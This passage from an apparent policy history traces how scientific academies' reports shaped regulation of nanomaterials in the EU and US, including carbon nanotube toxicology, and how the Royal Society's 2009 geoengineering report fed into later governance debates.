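The system was slow but did lead to decisions. In April 2016, nearly 12 years after the academies urged industry to hand over the missing data on zinc oxide, the EU added the nanoscale form to its list of permitted UV filters. In 2024 the Commission banned a dozen nanomaterials from cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum, copper and silver. The academies had not foreseen the spread of nanoscale silver in consumer products.

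Food law comes closest to treating nanoscale forms as new substances. Under the 2008 regulation on additives, an approved additive whose particle size changes, "for example through nanotechnology", counts as a different additive and needs its own entry on the EU list. A later regulation requires "nano" on ingredient lists, and since 2018 companies have needed authorisation, based on a safety assessment, to use engineered nanomaterials as novel foods. Under the law on biocides (products that kill pests and microbes), approval of an active ingredient does not cover its nanoscale form unless the approval mentions it. There are no equivalent general rules for clothes, paints or sports equipment, although the academies' advice on labels and safety assessment applied to all consumer products.

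The table counts from the academies' publication in July 2004 to the date each rule began to apply, to the nearest half year.

| EU law | Rule on nanomaterials | Adopted | Applied from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food additives, 1333/2008 | A change in particle size makes a different additive | December 2008 | January 2010 | 5½ years |
| Cosmetics, 1223/2009 | Prior notification, "nano" on labels | November 2009 | July 2013 | 9 years |
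| Biocides, 528/2012 | Separate approval, "nano" on labels | May 2012 | September 2013 | 9 years |
| Food information, 1169/2011 | "nano" on labels | October 2011 | December 2014 | 10½ years |
| Novel foods, 2015/2283 | Authorisation before sale | November 2015 | January 2018 | 13½ years |
| REACH annexes, 2018/1881 | Separate data on nanoscale forms | December 2018 | January 2020 | 15½ years |

Each delay includes time that legislators gave companies to adapt, which was more than three and a half years for cosmetics labels. REACH took longest, even though it was the only one of these laws already being negotiated when the academies reported. Once the EU had adopted it without provisions on nanomaterials, officials had a large new system to run and little wish to reopen the law. The other laws came up for revision soon afterwards, so legislators could add a clause about nanomaterials to texts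 they were already rewriting.

### Why a definition took years

A scientific report can define the nanoscale loosely, as the academies did when they described it as running from 100 nanometres down to the size of atoms, about 0.2 nanometres. But a manufacturer with a legal duty needs a test that gives the same answer in every laboratory. In 2009, as Parliament noted, there was still disagreement over whether to write "in the order of 100 nm or less" or "between 1 and 100 nm". Nor had anyone settled whether a material also had to have new or harmful properties to count.

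Real powders also contain a mix of particle sizes, so a definition has to state what share of the powder must be small and whether to measure that share by number or by weight. In a powder where 99 of every 100 particles are 50 nanometres wide and the other is one micrometre wide, nanoparticles make up 99% of the powder by number but only 1.2% by weight, because the large particle weighs 8,000 times as much as a small one. Weight is much easier to measure, but a definition based on it would exclude this powder under almost any threshold.

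In October 2011 the Commission defined a nanomaterial as any material, natural or manufactured, in which at least 50% of the particles, counted by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Particles stuck together in clumps count too. The Commission's 2010 draft had set the threshold at 1%, and its advisers on emerging health risks had suggested 0.15%. No toxicologist had shown that risk begins at 50%. A threshold of 1% or less would have covered a great many ordinary powders, while companies had some hope of measuring a 50% share, though particles in clumps remain hard to count.

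Food-grade titanium dioxide, a white colouring, shows the drawback of that choice. According to the European Food Safety Authority, no more than half of its particles were nanoscale, which put it at or below the threshold. In 2021 the authority concluded that it could not rule out that the additive damages DNA, and the EU banned it the next year. Regulators reached that decision through the routine re-evaluation of additives, and it did not depend on the definition of a nanomaterial.

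The 2011 definition was a recommendation, binding only where a law adopted it, as the biocides law and the REACH annexes did. Cosmetics law kept its own version, limited to manufactured materials that are insoluble or persist in the body, and food law kept another. In 2013 the Commission tried to align the food definition with the recommendation and exempt existing additives from the "nano" label, but Parliament vetoed the change. Parliament blocked another new food definition in 2024. The Commission had promised to review its recommendation by the end of 2014 but did not finish until June 2022. The revised definition kept the 50% threshold, covered only solid particles and removed an option to set a lower threshold where health concerns justified one.

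### The French register

France set up its own inventory without waiting for the EU to agree on one. A law of July 2010 and a decree of 2012 required companies to declare each year any nanomaterial they made, imported or distributed in quantities of at least 100 grams, a ten-thousandth of the REACH threshold. In 2013, the first year of declarations, companies filed about 3,400, covering roughly 500,000 tonnes. Britain's voluntary scheme had drawn about a dozen submissions in two years.

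Most of that half a million tonnes was carbon black and silica, which industry had used for decades. The French health and safety agency, which runs the register, complained in 2020 that much of the declared information was too poor to use. Still, French officials had a list of companies they could question, which British regulators had lacked. Belgium and Denmark set up their own registers. The Commission decided against one for the whole EU and in 2017 opened a public website that collects existing information.

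### How much the academies contributed

None of the main EU texts credits the academies. In its 2008 review, the Commission cited its own strategy papers, two EU scientific committees, the EU's ethics advisers and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that was coordinating safety tests. The preamble to the cosmetics law refers to the EU's own scientific committee. The lack of credit is weak evidence that the academies had no influence, because EU legislators rarely credit a national academy in a legal text. The academies' reasoning may have reached EU law indirectly. The EU's advisers on emerging health risks drew on the academies' report in a 2006 opinion on whether existing methods could assess nanoparticles, and the Commission cited that opinion.

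The chronology is a bigger problem for the academies' claim. The Commission published its nanotechnology strategy, which already called for early risk assessment, on 12 May 2004, 11 weeks before the academies reported. That March, experts at a Commission workshop had proposed that engineered nanoparticles get their own chemical registry numbers, that free particles be contained until their hazards were known, and that the law be revised where necessary. So the central idea of treating a nanoparticle as a different chemical was circulating in Brussels before the British report appeared. The academies asked the Commission to review its rules for consumer products and asked the new scientific committee to give nanoparticles priority. Both happened, but the Commission presented its review as part of its own action plan.

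The Commission and Parliament could also each have accurately quoted the academies' report in support of their opposing positions. The academies judged EU and British regulation "sufficiently broad and flexible" for the time being, which is close to what the Commission concluded in 2008. But they said legislators would have to modify some rules as a precaution, which is what Parliament demanded in 2009.

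Campaigners pressed for many of the same measures. Friends of the Earth published a report on nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics in 2006, and environmental and consumer groups welcomed Parliament's resolution. The laws also lack details that can be traced to the academies, which had proposed neither a six-month notice period nor the word "nano" in brackets. France, whose own agencies had studied nanomaterials, adopted the strictest reporting rule, while the government that had commissioned the academies' report kept reporting voluntary. The academies probably helped to make these demands respectable early on, but the best-documented pressure for the laws themselves came from Parliament.

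### The 2025 simplification package

In July 2025 the Commission proposed removing one of these rules as part of a drive to cut costs for business. Companies would no longer have had to give separate advance notification of cosmetics that contain nanomaterials, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)*. They would have kept the information in their own safety reports, where national authorities could consult it if they had concerns. Without notification, however, the Commission would have had much less chance to spot a reason for concern.

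Agence Europe's *MEPs take a position in favour of targeted simplification of rules* reported that MEPs wanted to keep the notification but drop the six-month wait, so that companies would only have to notify before putting a product on sale. The compromise of June 2026, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), follows that position. It keeps the full list of information that companies must send, including the toxicological profile. It also keeps the "nano" label and requires online sellers to show the ingredient list, so the label should now reach people who buy cosmetics online.

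Parliament gave its final approval on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, the trade site Premium Beauty News (2026) reported. Ministers approved the law in November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026), it was due to be published before the end of the year and take effect 20 days later. The Commission had also begun evaluating the whole cosmetics regulation, which could lead to further changes.

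The six-month waiting period gave the scientific committee a chance to examine the particles in a product, such as a cream, before anyone could buy it. In practice six months was seldom enough. Companies began notifying nanomaterials in 2013, but the bans on nanoscale gold, platinum and copper did not come until 2024.

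## The US academies' nanotechnology reports and American regulation

Between 2006 and 2013 the US academies' National Research Council published four reports that dealt wholly or partly with the risks of nanotechnology. Congress ordered the first and federal agencies requested the rest. These sponsors asked mainly whether the government was doing enough research and whether its plans made sense, and much less about rules.

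Most of this advice went to the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which President Clinton proposed in 2000. The NNI awards no grants itself. Officials from more than 20 agencies use it to coordinate their agencies' separate funding, which totaled about $1.1 billion in 2005.

### The 2006 study of molecular manufacturing

A 2003 act required the National Research Council to review the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) every three years. *A Matter of Size* (2006) was the first review. The act also ordered a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could work for manufacturing materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules drifting in a fluid bump into each other and stay together where they fit. Ice crystals form this way. The bacterial ribosome, a molecular machine with about 55 proteins, can also form this way in a test tube.

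The committee found that manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials such as membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. It doubted that the process alone could make complicated objects, because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each joining step fails with probability *p*, an object with *n* parts is flawless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one step in a million fails, an object of a thousand parts will be flawless 99.9% of the time, but one of ten million parts will be flawless only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting and purifying components along the way.

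The National Research Council committee then went beyond the question in the act and considered systems that would build complex objects with molecular precision, as Drexler had proposed. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to printing patterns at atomic scale. If the smallest feature in mass production kept halving every five years, from 90 nanometres at the time, industry would reach single atoms in about 40 years. But nobody could reliably predict what range of chemical reactions a molecular manufacturing system could carry out, how often it would make errors, how fast it would run or how efficiently it would use energy. The quality and complexity of its products were therefore unpredictable too, although theorists could calculate them. The committee also could not say which line of research would lead to such systems.

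It compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, interpreted this as hopefully as possible in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. A sceptic could have quoted the same chapter's remark that the key ideas lacked experimental demonstrations.

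The 2003 act had also required the Council to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The committee judged the evidence on safety inconclusive and recommended more research. It considered it "prudent to employ some precautionary measures" to protect workers, the public and the environment until better data arrived, but its formal recommendation covered only the research. An American regulator could therefore agree with the committee about precaution without taking any action, whereas the British academies had told named bodies to restrict particular uses.

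The agencies were planning safety research before the 2006 review, though the review may have encouraged this work. An interagency working group, which had been meeting informally since 2003, published 75 research priorities in September 2006, cut them to 25 the next year and issued a strategy in February 2008.

### The 2009 review and the agencies' reply

The NNI's coordination office asked the Council to review that strategy, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Nano Safety Research Plan Questioned* (2008). The National Academies set the task, which was to evaluate the strategy's scientific and technical aspects and comment in general terms on whether it would produce the information risk managers needed. A committee under the toxicologist David Eaton released its findings in December 2008 and published the final version in 2009.

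In *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, the central chapter of the National Research Council's review, the committee concluded that the federal document was not a strategy. The committee listed nine elements that a risk-research strategy should have, including goals, a budget and someone accountable for results, and found most of them missing. The working group had compared its research needs with projects that agencies funded in 2006, many of which had little to do with risk. The committee thought the agencies should have asked what research the country needed, but had instead asked what they could do with their existing capabilities.

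The committee attributed this partly to the NNI's structure. The working group coordinated 18 agencies but could not direct them or move their money, so it could do little more than compile their separate plans. The NNI also had to promote nanotechnology while examining its dangers, and the working group had written that agencies should not fill gaps in safety research at the expense of basic science. The committee suggested that Congress and the executive branch consider the precedent of 1974, when Congress took nuclear regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power.

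Witnesses from consumer, labour and industry organisations had made similar complaints. A Consumers Union official called the strategy a "laundry list of ad hoc projects", and a trade union hygienist said it lacked goals. DuPont's head of regulatory affairs asked who had the authority to carry it out. An official of the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, wanted a "top-down" view.

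The agencies replied on 5 January 2009 in the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review*. They thanked the Council, then alleged five broad factual errors and listed smaller ones, including spelling mistakes, in appendices. Their main objection was that the committee had judged a general account of how agencies would coordinate as if it were an implementation plan. They also said that the director of the White House science office was accountable for all federal nanotechnology research, and that a new structure with its own budget authority was outside the committee's agreed task.

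The office's reply was strongest on consultation. The committee had written that the strategy had "essentially no stakeholder input" from outside the federal agencies. The office listed workshops, a public meeting in January 2007, months of open comment and research priorities submitted by the electronics and chemical industries. The committee knew about the public comments but did not consider them active engagement, and the final text kept the disputed phrase.

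The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, had examined 119 projects that five agencies counted as safety research in 2006. It found that 22 were not mainly about risk, and many of those explored ways of using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. This partly supports the committee's argument about irrelevant projects, but it is milder than the committee's conclusion that the "vast majority" of 246 listed projects had little or no direct value to people making decisions about risk. The two reviews used different lists and different tests, and a project can study a hazard without helping anyone decide what to do about it.

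Outside government, the review pleased people who had been asking for more safety research. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* (2008), David Rejeski of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies welcomed its "lessons learned". His colleague Andrew Maynard, who had pressed Congress for a better research plan, sat on the committee, so Rejeski's endorsement was not independent.

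Bart Gordon, the chairman of the House science committee, cited the review in support of a bill that would have required a safety research plan and made a White House official responsible for it. The House passed versions in 2008 and 2009, but the Senate passed neither. The first House vote came before the review, so Gordon was using it to support a policy he already favoured.

In the chapter "Elements of an Effective Nanotechnology Risk-Research Strategy" of the National Research Council's 2009 review, the committee called the 2004 British report "seminal". It admired how the British set research objectives and reviewed progress, but said it was not judging the substance of their plan. The British plan had little funding, while American agencies were spending far more without a comparable plan.

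### The 2012 strategy and the 2013 progress report

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked the Council to write a strategy itself, estimate its cost and return later to check progress. The National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) acknowledged that the NNI's 2011 draft strategy had fixed some of the earlier faults. This is the best evidence that the 2009 criticism had an effect, since the agencies had promised in their reply to consider it.

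The new committee mainly complained that scientists had described the same research gaps in workshop after workshop without anyone filling them. Researchers had done little work on nanomaterials that people swallow, or on the more complex materials about to reach the market. Most laboratory studies of hazard used cells in dishes, often at doses many times higher than anyone would encounter in real life.

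The committee asked for a surprisingly small increase in funding, about a fifth. It wanted core safety research to stay at about $120 million a year for five years, with at least $22–24 million a year more for shared data systems, measuring instruments, standard test materials, studies of where nanomaterials come from, and research networks. It also repeated the request for a body separate from the promotion of nanotechnology, with the authority and budget to direct the research.

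| Financial year | Reported federal safety research | Share of nanotechnology research | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | 3% | About a fifth was not mainly about risk, according to GAO |
| 2008 | At least $58.6 million | Not stated | The coordination office's own figure |
| 2010 | About $90 million | About 5% | GAO doubted whether 18% of the projects it reviewed were mainly about risk |
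| 2012 | $123.5 million | 5.8% | The president's request, not actual spending |

These figures show safety research growing faster than nanotechnology research as a whole. But the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009) pointed out that safety spending had nearly doubled between 2005 and 2008, mostly before the critical review. In 2005, the campaign group Environmental Defense had asked for at least $100 million a year. The academies were supporting an increase that others had already called for and agencies had already begun.

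A year later, the National Research Council's *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2013) graded progress as green, yellow or red. Only one of 20 research indicators, detecting and tracking nanomaterials in simple, well-understood conditions, was green. The red indicators included instruments for following particles as they change inside living things, and models of how much material escapes during a product's life. The committee did not try to attribute progress to any particular report or plan, and a year was too short for new research programmes to produce results.

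It again found little progress towards an integrated federal strategy and again recommended putting one agency in charge. The government kept the NNI as a coordinating body. In 2014 the NNI published its own progress review, organised around its 2011 strategy rather than the Council's.

### What regulators did

The EPA tried voluntary reporting first. From January 2008 to December 2009, its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program invited companies to submit what they already knew about their nanomaterials or, in a more demanding version, to help develop new test data. By January 2009, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to the more demanding version. The EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials probably on the market had not been reported. As in Britain's smaller scheme, companies faced no penalty for staying out.

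The EPA proposed compulsory reporting on certain nanoscale substances in 2015 and adopted a rule in January 2017. Companies that had recently made or processed them had to report once, by August 2018, on quantities, uses, exposure and any safety data they already held. Anyone planning a new nanoscale form generally had to report 135 days before making it. The rule did not require new tests, and it exempted companies with sales below $11 million a year.

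In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding guidance advising companies to consider whether a product contained material engineered to be roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size, or larger material up to 1,000 nanometres whose behaviour depended on its size. It encouraged makers of food ingredients and cosmetics to consult it early, and it issued further guidance on drugs in 2022. Drugs need FDA approval anyway, but most cosmetic ingredients do not, so the advice mattered most for cosmetics, where the agency had the least power to insist on it.

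### Why the rules stayed light

One explanation is that the sponsors mostly asked for research plans and got them. The 2006 report fits this less well, because Congress had also asked about standards and guidelines, yet the committee's formal recommendation on safety covered only research. The 2012 report fits better. Its committee wanted inventories of nanomaterials in production and use, which regulators in several countries lacked. It noted in a footnote that if industry reporting were to contribute, someone would have to define precisely who should report on what, but it did not recommend making companies report. When the 2009 committee raised questions of authority and budgets, the agencies replied that they had not asked about those. A regulator therefore had no academy recommendation for compulsory reporting to cite, even if many committee members might have supported one.

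But the British academies did recommend binding measures, and their government did not turn them into national rules. A bolder American report might not have led to rules either. The sponsors' choice of questions explains what the American reports advised better than it explains how the United States regulated nanotechnology.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA review new chemicals before companies made them, but in January 2008 the agency decided that a nanoscale form of a listed chemical was not new if its molecular identity was the same. The British academies had wanted regulators to abandon this position. For existing chemicals, the EPA generally had to show possible risk or substantial exposure before it could require tests, which was harder when it lacked data. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators, listed "possibly inadequate statutory authority"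 among the problems and set out options for Congress to expand or restrict that authority. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to require tests.

The statute does not explain the delay over reporting, however. The EPA based its 2017 rule on a power it had held since 1976, and it could have used that power to require reports in 2008 instead of asking for volunteers. Better explanations are industry's resistance to disclosure and the low priority of a problem with no confirmed victims. Companies could support safety research, as DuPont and the American Chemistry Council did before the 2009 committee, and still oppose rules that would expose their products to scrutiny.

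No clear outbreak of disease forced regulators to act. In 2009 Chinese doctors linked lung damage in seven female factory workers, two of whom died, to nanoparticles in a coating they had sprayed. But the women had worked in a badly ventilated room with other toxic substances, and many toxicologists doubted that the particles caused the damage. The academies may have needed a scandal to influence regulation, and none happened. That would also explain the similar outcome in Britain.

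### What toxicologists have learned about nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes were an exception. The EPA treated them as potentially new chemicals because their molecular structure differs from that of graphite or diamond. It reviewed them case by case and often required protective equipment for workers and limits on release. For some, it also required a 90-day inhalation study in rats. The legal test was based on molecular identity rather than danger, but it covered the nanomaterial for which evidence of harm later became strongest.

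In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal research agency for workplace hazards, recommended limiting airborne nanotubes and nanofibres to one microgram per cubic metre, averaged over a working day. The legally binding limit for respirable synthetic graphite dust is 5,000 times higher. Employers did not have to follow the recommendation, but it gave them a specific limit to aim for.

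In October 2014, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified one type of nanotube as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". This type, called MWCNT-7, is long, rigid and many-walled, and it had caused mesothelioma, the cancer of the body's internal linings associated with asbestos, when injected into rodents. IARC placed all other nanotubes in its "not classifiable" group because the evidence was too thin to judge. It had no human cancer data for any type.

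Two later experiments filled some of the gaps. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats breathing MWCNT-7 for two years developed lung cancers but not mesothelioma. Males developed lung cancers at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre, 200 times the recommended American workplace limit. In 2017 a British team that included Donaldson, whose earlier mouse study had tested the asbestos comparison, placed long nanotubes directly in the chest cavities of mice. Some of the mice developed mesothelioma, with damage to the same tumour-suppressing genes often lost in the human disease. The comparison with asbestos has therefore held up for long, stiff tubes, but it is a poor guide to short or tangled ones. The 2017 experiment also does not show how many inhaled fibres would reach the lining of a worker's chest.

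The EU has since classified multi-walled carbon nanotubes at least 30 nanometres wide and five micrometres long as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. Studies of exposed workers have found signs of inflammation and of processes linked to scarring in blood or sputum, but have not established that these workers get more cancer. Companies began making nanotubes in quantity only in the 2000s, and mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes asbestos.

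## The Royal Society's 2009 geoengineering report and what followed

The Royal Society began its study of geoengineering on its own initiative in 2008, when interest in deliberately cooling the planet was growing faster than knowledge of how to do it. In 2006 the atmospheric scientist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen had urged scientists to reconsider the idea of putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Companies hoped to fertilise the ocean with iron and earn carbon credits for the carbon dioxide that the extra plankton absorbed. Global emissions were rising by about 3% a year. The Society published its report, *Geoengineering the climate*, on 1 September 2009.

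### Removing carbon dioxide and reflecting sunlight

Sunlight delivers an average of 342 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects 107 of these and absorbs 235, which it sends back to space as heat. Extra carbon dioxide holds back some of that heat, so the surface warms until outgoing heat again matches absorbed sunlight. Doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level creates an imbalance of about 4 watts per square metre. The Society's working group used an estimate that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a range of 2 to 4.5°C.

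Engineers could correct the imbalance in two ways. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air, so more heat escapes. Solar geoengineering, which the Society called solar radiation management (SRM), reflects a little more sunlight before the Earth absorbs it.

Capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air is an example of removal. In one design, a plant passes air through a strong solution of sodium hydroxide, which reacts with the carbon dioxide to form sodium carbonate. Slaked lime turns the sodium carbonate back into sodium hydroxide and leaves calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk. Heating the calcium carbonate drives off nearly pure carbon dioxide, which the operator can pump into an old oil or gas field. It also leaves quicklime, which water turns back into slaked lime. Because the chemicals are reused, the main costs are equipment and energy.

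Carbon dioxide is difficult to remove from the air because it makes up only 0.04% of it. Even a perfect plant would have to process about 1.4 million cubic metres of air to collect one tonne of carbon dioxide. The working group assumed that removing 300 billion tonnes of carbon over a century would reduce the imbalance by about 1 watt per square metre. At that rate, cancelling a doubling of carbon dioxide would mean removing about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century, compared with the 8.5 billion the world was then emitting each year from fossil fuels. Removal therefore takes decades to have a noticeable effect on temperature.

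The best-known form of solar geoengineering imitates the cooling effect of volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the lower stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up in the tropics. The gas would turn into droplets of sulphuric acid a few tenths of a micrometre wide, which scatter sunlight well. Rain quickly washes such droplets out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere they last for a year or more and spread around the globe. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo produced droplets of this kind and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C. To offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, the droplets would have to reduce the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by a little under 2%. One estimate is that this would take 1.5 to 5 million tonnes of sulphur a year.

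The working group thought stratospheric aerosols would be cheap, though its figures were rough. It put the cost at tens of billions of dollars a year in one place, but its table comparing methods used the lowest published estimate, which comes to less than $1 billion a year to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both figures are small compared with the roughly $1 trillion a year it gave for cutting emissions.

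Dimming the sun to offset greenhouse warming would not restore the old climate. Dimming cools the tropics most, while greenhouse warming is greatest near the poles. Climate models that combine the two effects show slightly cooler tropics, slightly warmer high latitudes and less rain than before. One modelling study found weaker summer monsoons in Asia and Africa, on which billions of people depend for food. Global ozone fell about 2% below its expected level after Pinatubo erupted. The oceans would keep becoming more acidic because the carbon dioxide would remain in the air.

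### Stopping abruptly, and cutting emissions less

Solar geoengineering hides warming without removing its cause. If the flights stopped, the droplets would fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, while the carbon dioxide that had built up would stay for centuries. The hidden warming would then arrive rapidly, giving people and ecosystems less time to adapt. The working group called this the termination problem. The more warming a programme hid, the more dangerous it would be for a war, financial crisis or change of government to interrupt it. The group wanted any large programme to have "a clear and credible exit strategy", such as phasing it out over a few decades while carbon dioxide removal took over.

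Another worry was that politicians might make less effort to cut emissions now if they believed that engineers could cool the planet later. Economists call this moral hazard, just as insurance can make people more careless. Greenpeace was among those who raised the point with the working group, which thought it plausible but found little evidence either way. The group's own small inquiry, made up of four focus groups, gave slight evidence of the opposite. Several participants said that seeing government and industry invest in geoengineering would make them more willing to save energy themselves, and this reaction was strongest among some of the climate sceptics. But the moral hazard argument is mainly about governments and fossil fuel companies, and what members of the public say in a focus group is little guide to how either would behave.

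### Twelve members and four scores

John Shepherd, an earth system scientist at Southampton, chaired the working group. Its twelve members came from science, economics, law and social science and spent twelve months on the study, according to the Royal Society. They called for evidence, commissioned a telephone poll of 1,000 people and consulted a panel of ethicists. In the poll, 47% opposed considering stratospheric aerosols and 22% supported it.

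Two members, David Keith and Ken Caldeira, were among the world's most prominent geoengineering researchers. The section on air capture relied heavily on Keith's papers, and the one on aerosols used Caldeira's climate simulations. An advisory body on a young subject can hardly avoid drawing on its members' own research, since few other people know the material. A separate panel reviewed the work, but the Society did not show the reviewers the final draft or ask them to endorse the conclusions.

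The group scored each method from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on effectiveness, affordability, timeliness and safety. Effectiveness meant how much cooling a method could achieve and how sound its science was. Cheaper methods scored higher on affordability. Timeliness covered readiness and speed of effect, and safety covered side effects and the potential for large-scale failure. The table shows some of the scores.

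| Method | Effectiveness | Affordability | Timeliness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting forests | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air | 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 5 |
| Fertilising the ocean | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Painting roofs and roads white | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Brightening clouds over the sea | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stratospheric aerosols | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reflectors in space | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

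The decimals suggest more precision than the group intended. It shifted two scores slightly so that symbols on a chart would not overlap. It also refused to add the scores up, because doing so would mean deciding how much safety is worth in money or speed. A simple total gives stratospheric aerosols 14 points and air capture 12.9, yet the group preferred carbon removal to solar geoengineering wherever time allowed. That preference reflected a value judgement about safety and sustainability, which the group stated in its recommendations rather than in the scores.

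### What the Society recommended

The report first recommended that governments agree to cut global emissions to at least 50% below 1990 levels by 2050, and it concluded that nothing known about geoengineering was a reason to do less. Carbon dioxide removal methods should come into use once they had proved safe, effective, sustainable and affordable. Solar geoengineering should be used only temporarily, and only if the world needed to limit temperatures quickly.

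The group asked two government departments and the research councils to spend about £10 million a year for ten years on geoengineering research, roughly twice what the 2004 group had wanted for nanoparticles. It also asked the Society to work with foreign partners on a voluntary code of practice for researchers. It asked a United Nations body to review which treaties applied and where the gaps were.

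ETC Group, which had called for a moratorium on nanotechnology, wanted one on geoengineering experiments too. The working group opposed it, citing Collingridge's dilemma, and argued that a ban would block useful research and stop responsible scientists while reckless ones carried on. Yet it called it "highly undesirable" for anyone to begin large-scale research or deployment with effects across borders before rules were in place, unless the only such effect was to remove greenhouse gases. In practice this meant halting large experiments and allowing small ones. The group left the code of practice to define the boundary, a *de minimis* standard below which experiments would need no special regulation.

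### Parliament and the Oxford Principles

Members of Parliament had taken up geoengineering before the Society reported. In March 2009 a Commons committee called it a possible "Plan B" and urged the government to pay for research. *The Regulation of Geoengineering* (2010), from that committee's successor, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, quotes the Society's call for work on governance in explaining why the committee chose to examine regulation. The Society therefore influenced the question the MPs asked. Bart Gordon, the US House science committee chairman who had backed the nanotechnology safety bill, had also suggested that the two committees work on a topic together.

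The inquiry prompted the most influential set of rules for the field. In December 2009 Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues (2009), in *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research*, proposed five rules, which became known as the Oxford Principles:

- Governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
- The public should take part in decisions about it.
- Researchers should disclose their work and publish the results openly.
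- Independent experts should assess the impacts.
- Governance arrangements should be in place before anyone deploys a method.

Steve Rayner and Catherine Redgwell had served on the Society's working group, and their co-author Nick Pidgeon had served on the 2004 nanotechnology group. Pidgeon also gave evidence to the committee on behalf of the research councils. The principles are evidence that the Society's experts were influential, but the principles were not in the report.

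The committee endorsed all five as a foundation but found them vague. It asked what "public good" meant, whether the people affected by a test could veto it, and whether limits on patents would deter investors. It rejected even a short ban on solar geoengineering tests because it thought a ban would probably be unenforceable and would be likely to drive researchers into secrecy. It would allow small tests if they followed agreed principles, had negligible or predictable environmental effects, and had no environmental effects across borders.

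No department had commissioned the Society's report, so none had to reply to it, but the government had to answer the MPs. In its *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010), the UK government agreed that large field tests needed governance first and that a blanket ban would be wrong. It considered a comprehensive set of rules premature and wanted an international review of gaps in existing law, much as the Society had proposed. It said the details of the five principles needed "more in-depth discussion".

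In *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, a case study for REF, the national assessment of university research, Oxford University later claimed that the government had accepted the principles and that governance was now a necessary condition for responsible research. The government's own words do not go that far, and the assessment rewards universities for influence on policy.

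### A threshold nobody could agree

In 2010 the Society set up the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative with an academy for scientists in developing countries and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) reports that the initiative's participants could not agree where to draw the boundary that the working group had left undefined, or whether to draw one at all. Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, thought the attempt to draw one was misguided. He argued that by offering a scientific definition of which experiments should worry people, the Society proposed to take care of the issue on the public's behalf.

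Others kept trying to draw a line between kinds of research. Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson proposed banning experiments above an upper limit, where the environmental effect would be detectable, and freely allowing those below a much lower one. The climate scientist Alan Robock preferred to separate indoor from outdoor research. His line is easy to check, but it puts a spray of salt water in the same category as a release of sulphur. Limits based on effect follow the physical risk more closely, but experiments between the two would still be disputed.

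### The 2010 and 2013 international decisions

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty on protecting living things, asked governments not to allow climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks had been properly considered. They exempted small-scale research in a controlled setting. The decision extended a 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation. The Society's working group had criticised the earlier decision because it exempted only small studies in coastal waters, where fertilisation trials are of little scientific use.

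The 2010 decision is not binding law, though campaigners call it a moratorium. It only invites governments to consider its guidance, it has no means of enforcement, and the United States has never joined the convention. It is therefore a political commitment that opponents of an experiment can cite. The Society had argued against a moratorium a year earlier, so governments took a more cautious position than the academy did.

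Rules for the sea also began to develop before the report. In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, the main treaties on dumping waste at sea, resolved that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they added a procedure for assessing such research. The working group had described this system as a possible model for other experiments, so at least some of the influence went from the treaties to the academy.

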